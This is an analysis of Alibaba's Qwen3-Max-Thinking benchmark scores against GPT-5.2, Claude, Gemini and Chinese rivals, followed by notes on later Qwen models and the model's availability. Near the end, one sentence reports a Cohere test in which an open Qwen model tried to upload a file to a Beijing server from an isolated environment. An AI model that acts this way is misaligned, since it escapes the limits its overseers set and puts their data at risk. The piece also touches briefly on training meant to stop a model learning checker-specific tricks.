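| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 85.0 | 85.7 | −4.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 95.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 94.5 | 92.8 | −3.1 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 90.5 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.7 | +0.3 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 82.4 | 87.4 | −5.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 25.1 | 30.2 | −7.3 |
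| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 80.8 | 85.9 | −4.8 |
| HMMT February 25 | 99.4 | – | 97.5 | 92.5 | 98.0 | −1.4 |
| HMMT November 25 | – | – | 93.3 | 90.2 | 94.7 | +1.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 78.3 | 83.9 | −2.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 73.1 | 75.3 | −5.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 49.8 | +4.0 |
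| IFBench (following instructions) | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 60.7 | 70.9 | −4.5 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 47.3 | 63.3 | −0.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (answers judged by a model) | 80.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 | 66.5 | 90.2 | +8.5 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 80.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 | 82.1 | −3.6 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 67.7 | −9.8 |
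| Vita Bench (errands such as food orders) | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 44.1 | 40.9 | −15.4 |
| Deep Planning (plans with many constraints) | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 28.7 | −15.9 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 72.7 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 65.0 | 68.7 | −5.3 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the best reported score on four tests, but two of those leads mean little. It led by 0.3 points on C-Eval and by less than half a problem on the November HMMT, where Alibaba gave no score for GPT-5.2 or Claude.

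Qwen's lead on Humanity's Last Exam with tools is larger, though it depends on the search tool as well as the model. Without tools, Qwen trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.3 points and GPT-5.2 by 5.3. VentureBeat's headline, *Qwen3-Max Thinking beats Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam*, is therefore true only with tools, as the article explains. Song reported a much wider lead, 58.3 against 45.5 for GPT-5.2 and 45.8 for Gemini, but compared Qwen's heavy mode with the other models' standard scores.

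Qwen's biggest lead was on Arena-Hard v2, but the test seems to favour Alibaba's models. In September 2025, Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 86.1 without thinking, more than Alibaba later reported for Gemini 3 Pro. The preview was far behind Gemini on science questions, so it was probably not the better model overall. Alibaba's models may write the kind of answer that the test's AI judge prefers.

### Was "comparable" fair?

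Comparing Qwen with each rival separately gives a clearer answer than counting first places. Each average below covers every test for which Alibaba gave scores for both Qwen and that rival.

| Rival | Tests in common | Qwen ahead | Rival ahead | Qwen's average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 18 | 7 | 11 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 7 | 10 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 8 | 11 | −1.3 |
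| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 17 | 2 | +5.7 |

Each American model beat Qwen on more tests than it lost, but its average score was only about a point higher, so "comparable" is a fair description. Without Arena-Hard, the average deficits grow to between 1.3 and 1.9 points. Alibaba also chose the tests, and a different selection could have moved the averages by more than these deficits.

Qwen compared less well with its rivals on tool use. Average scores across Tau2-Bench, BFCL-V4, Vita Bench and Deep Planning were about 63 for Claude, 58 for Gemini, 57 for GPT-5.2 and 55 for Qwen. Even DeepSeek V3.2 beat Qwen on Vita Bench. The largest gap in the table was on Deep Planning, but it mostly reflects an unusually good result for GPT-5.2, since Qwen beat both Gemini and DeepSeek there. Even on Alibaba's figures, a company choosing a model to handle bookings or orders would have had good reason to prefer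 Claude.

General knowledge was another weakness. Qwen came last of the five on MMLU-Redux and fourth on MMLU-Pro, though it led on the Chinese-language C-Eval.

### Artificial Analysis's ranking

Artificial Analysis published its results on 29 January and compared the model mainly with other Chinese ones. A dash means its announcement included no figure.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Humanity's Last Exam | IFBench | GDPval-AA (office tasks) | AA-Omniscience |
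|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | – | 70% | 1316 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 22% | – | 1186 | −23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 25% | 68% | 1192 | – |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 26% | 71% | 1170 | −34 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40 | 22% | – | 1074 | −30 |

Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, was clearly ahead of Qwen. It scored seven points more on the index while writing about the same amount of text, 89 million tokens against 86 million. Based on the GDPval-AA ratings, Qwen's work would win only about 30 per cent of comparisons with Kimi's, but 47 or 48 per cent against DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

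The score on AA-Omniscience, where a model may decline to answer, is roughly:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / number of questions

Qwen's −34 could mean that out of 100 questions it got 33 right and 67 wrong, or that it got 20 right, got 54 wrong and declined 26. The first result would reflect more knowledge but also more guessing, so the score alone can't separate lack of knowledge from overconfidence. Either way, wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 34 per 100 questions, a poor result for such a large model.

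### Why the two rankings disagree

Alibaba's tests and the Artificial Analysis index differ most clearly on DeepSeek V3.2, which lost to Qwen on 17 of the 19 tests but finished two points ahead of it on the index.

Alibaba's scoring does not seem to be the main reason. When Artificial Analysis ran Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Qwen's lead over DeepSeek shrank only from about five points to about four.

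The choice of tests matters more. Five of the ten tests in the index have a counterpart in Alibaba's table: GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench, AA-LCR and Tau2-Bench. The other five are GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, two programming tests (SciCode and Terminal-Bench Hard) and the physics test CritPt. DeepSeek beat Qwen on the first two. The index leaves out several mathematics tests that are in Alibaba's table, as well as Arena-Hard v2, where Qwen led DeepSeek by 23.7 points.

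DeepSeek V3.2 was the only Chinese competitor in Alibaba's table, so readers could not see how Qwen compared with Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 or MiniMax-M2.1. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Moonshot and GLM's developer, Z.ai, were leading the field in open weights at the time. Alibaba's model was closed and scored lower than theirs.

Few other outsiders tested the final version. Vals AI ranked it low on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps partly because of a tight output limit, but Qwen also came fourth of five on that test in Alibaba's own table.

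### The models that followed

Alibaba's next Max model to attract attention was Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, in March 2026. It scored 1464 on LMArena. Alibaba Cloud said this score put Alibaba among the top five companies on the site and first in China. The model also ranked fifth in mathematics and tenth on expert-level requests. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview came next, followed by a new flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, on 20 May.

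Alibaba presented Qwen3.7-Max as a model for agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling tools many times. TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model made more than 1,000 tool calls while rewriting low-level code for a new chip. Alibaba said the rewritten code ran about ten times as fast as the original.

When training Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba separately varied the task, the software through which the model called tools, and the program that checked the result. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* explains that this was meant to stop the model from learning tricks that worked in only one set-up. The model ranked seventh on the Artificial Analysis index. It still had closed weights and, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-max*, handled only text.

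Qwen3.8-Max followed in early August with 2.4 trillion parameters and support for image and video input. Alibaba (2026) reported that it ranked fifth on LMArena's text leaderboard, two places below where Qwen3-Max-Preview had ranked against older competitors.

Four tests appear in both the January table and the August one on Qwen's Hugging Face page:

| Test | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
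|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.4 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.2 | 41.4 | 43.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| IFBench | 70.9 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

With tools, neither successor reached the 58.3 that Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored in heavy mode, though Alibaba may have changed the test conditions between January and August.

Qwen3.8-Max improved on Qwen3.7-Max most in agent work. It scored 56.6 on DeepSWE, a programming test, up from 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max, while the GPQA score hardly changed. The Artificial Analysis index score also rose, from 47 to 58, though both scores come from a newer version of the index and can't be compared with those from January. The average cost of a task on the index more than doubled, from $0.54 to $1.13, because Qwen3.8-Max wrote so much text.

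Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but kept some features for its paid service. The open version takes only text, and users cannot turn its thinking mode off. By default it handles 262,144 tokens, compared with a million in the paid version. The licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model or sell coding assistants built on it need a separate licence once their annual revenue passes $50 million.

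Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max on 16 November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model again has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. The input price is a quarter higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lowest Singapore rate, and the output price is a quarter lower. Alibaba said Qwen4-Max needed fewer tokens than its predecessor, which cut the average cost of a task on an internal test from $4.43 to $1.67.

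Qwen4-Max's results were as uneven as those of the January release. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5's 74.2, but only 48.5 on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

Alibaba discussed safety when it launched Qwen4-Max, which it had not done in the Qwen3-Max announcements. It said it had removed training data that would make the model better at carrying out cyberattacks, and had added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan noted that the AI company Cohere had reported a month before the launch that an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment.

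### Is Qwen3-Max-Thinking still available?

Alibaba was apparently still offering the final version in August 2026. In its documentation from that month, Alibaba Cloud recommends Qwen3.8-Max but still lists qwen3-max among the models that can use the web extractor. That tool requires thinking mode, which the September release never had, so the name must have referred to the January snapshot.

Its status since then is unclear. In June, the reseller EmpirioLabs marked Alibaba Cloud's qwen3-max for retirement on 8 September, but Alibaba's retirement list shows no batch on that date. Alibaba may have postponed the retirement, which its rules allow. The model could have been in the 10 October batch, or it could be in one planned for 19 January 2027. To find out, anyone who still depends on qwen3-max-2026-01-23 would have to check the individual notices or send the model a request.
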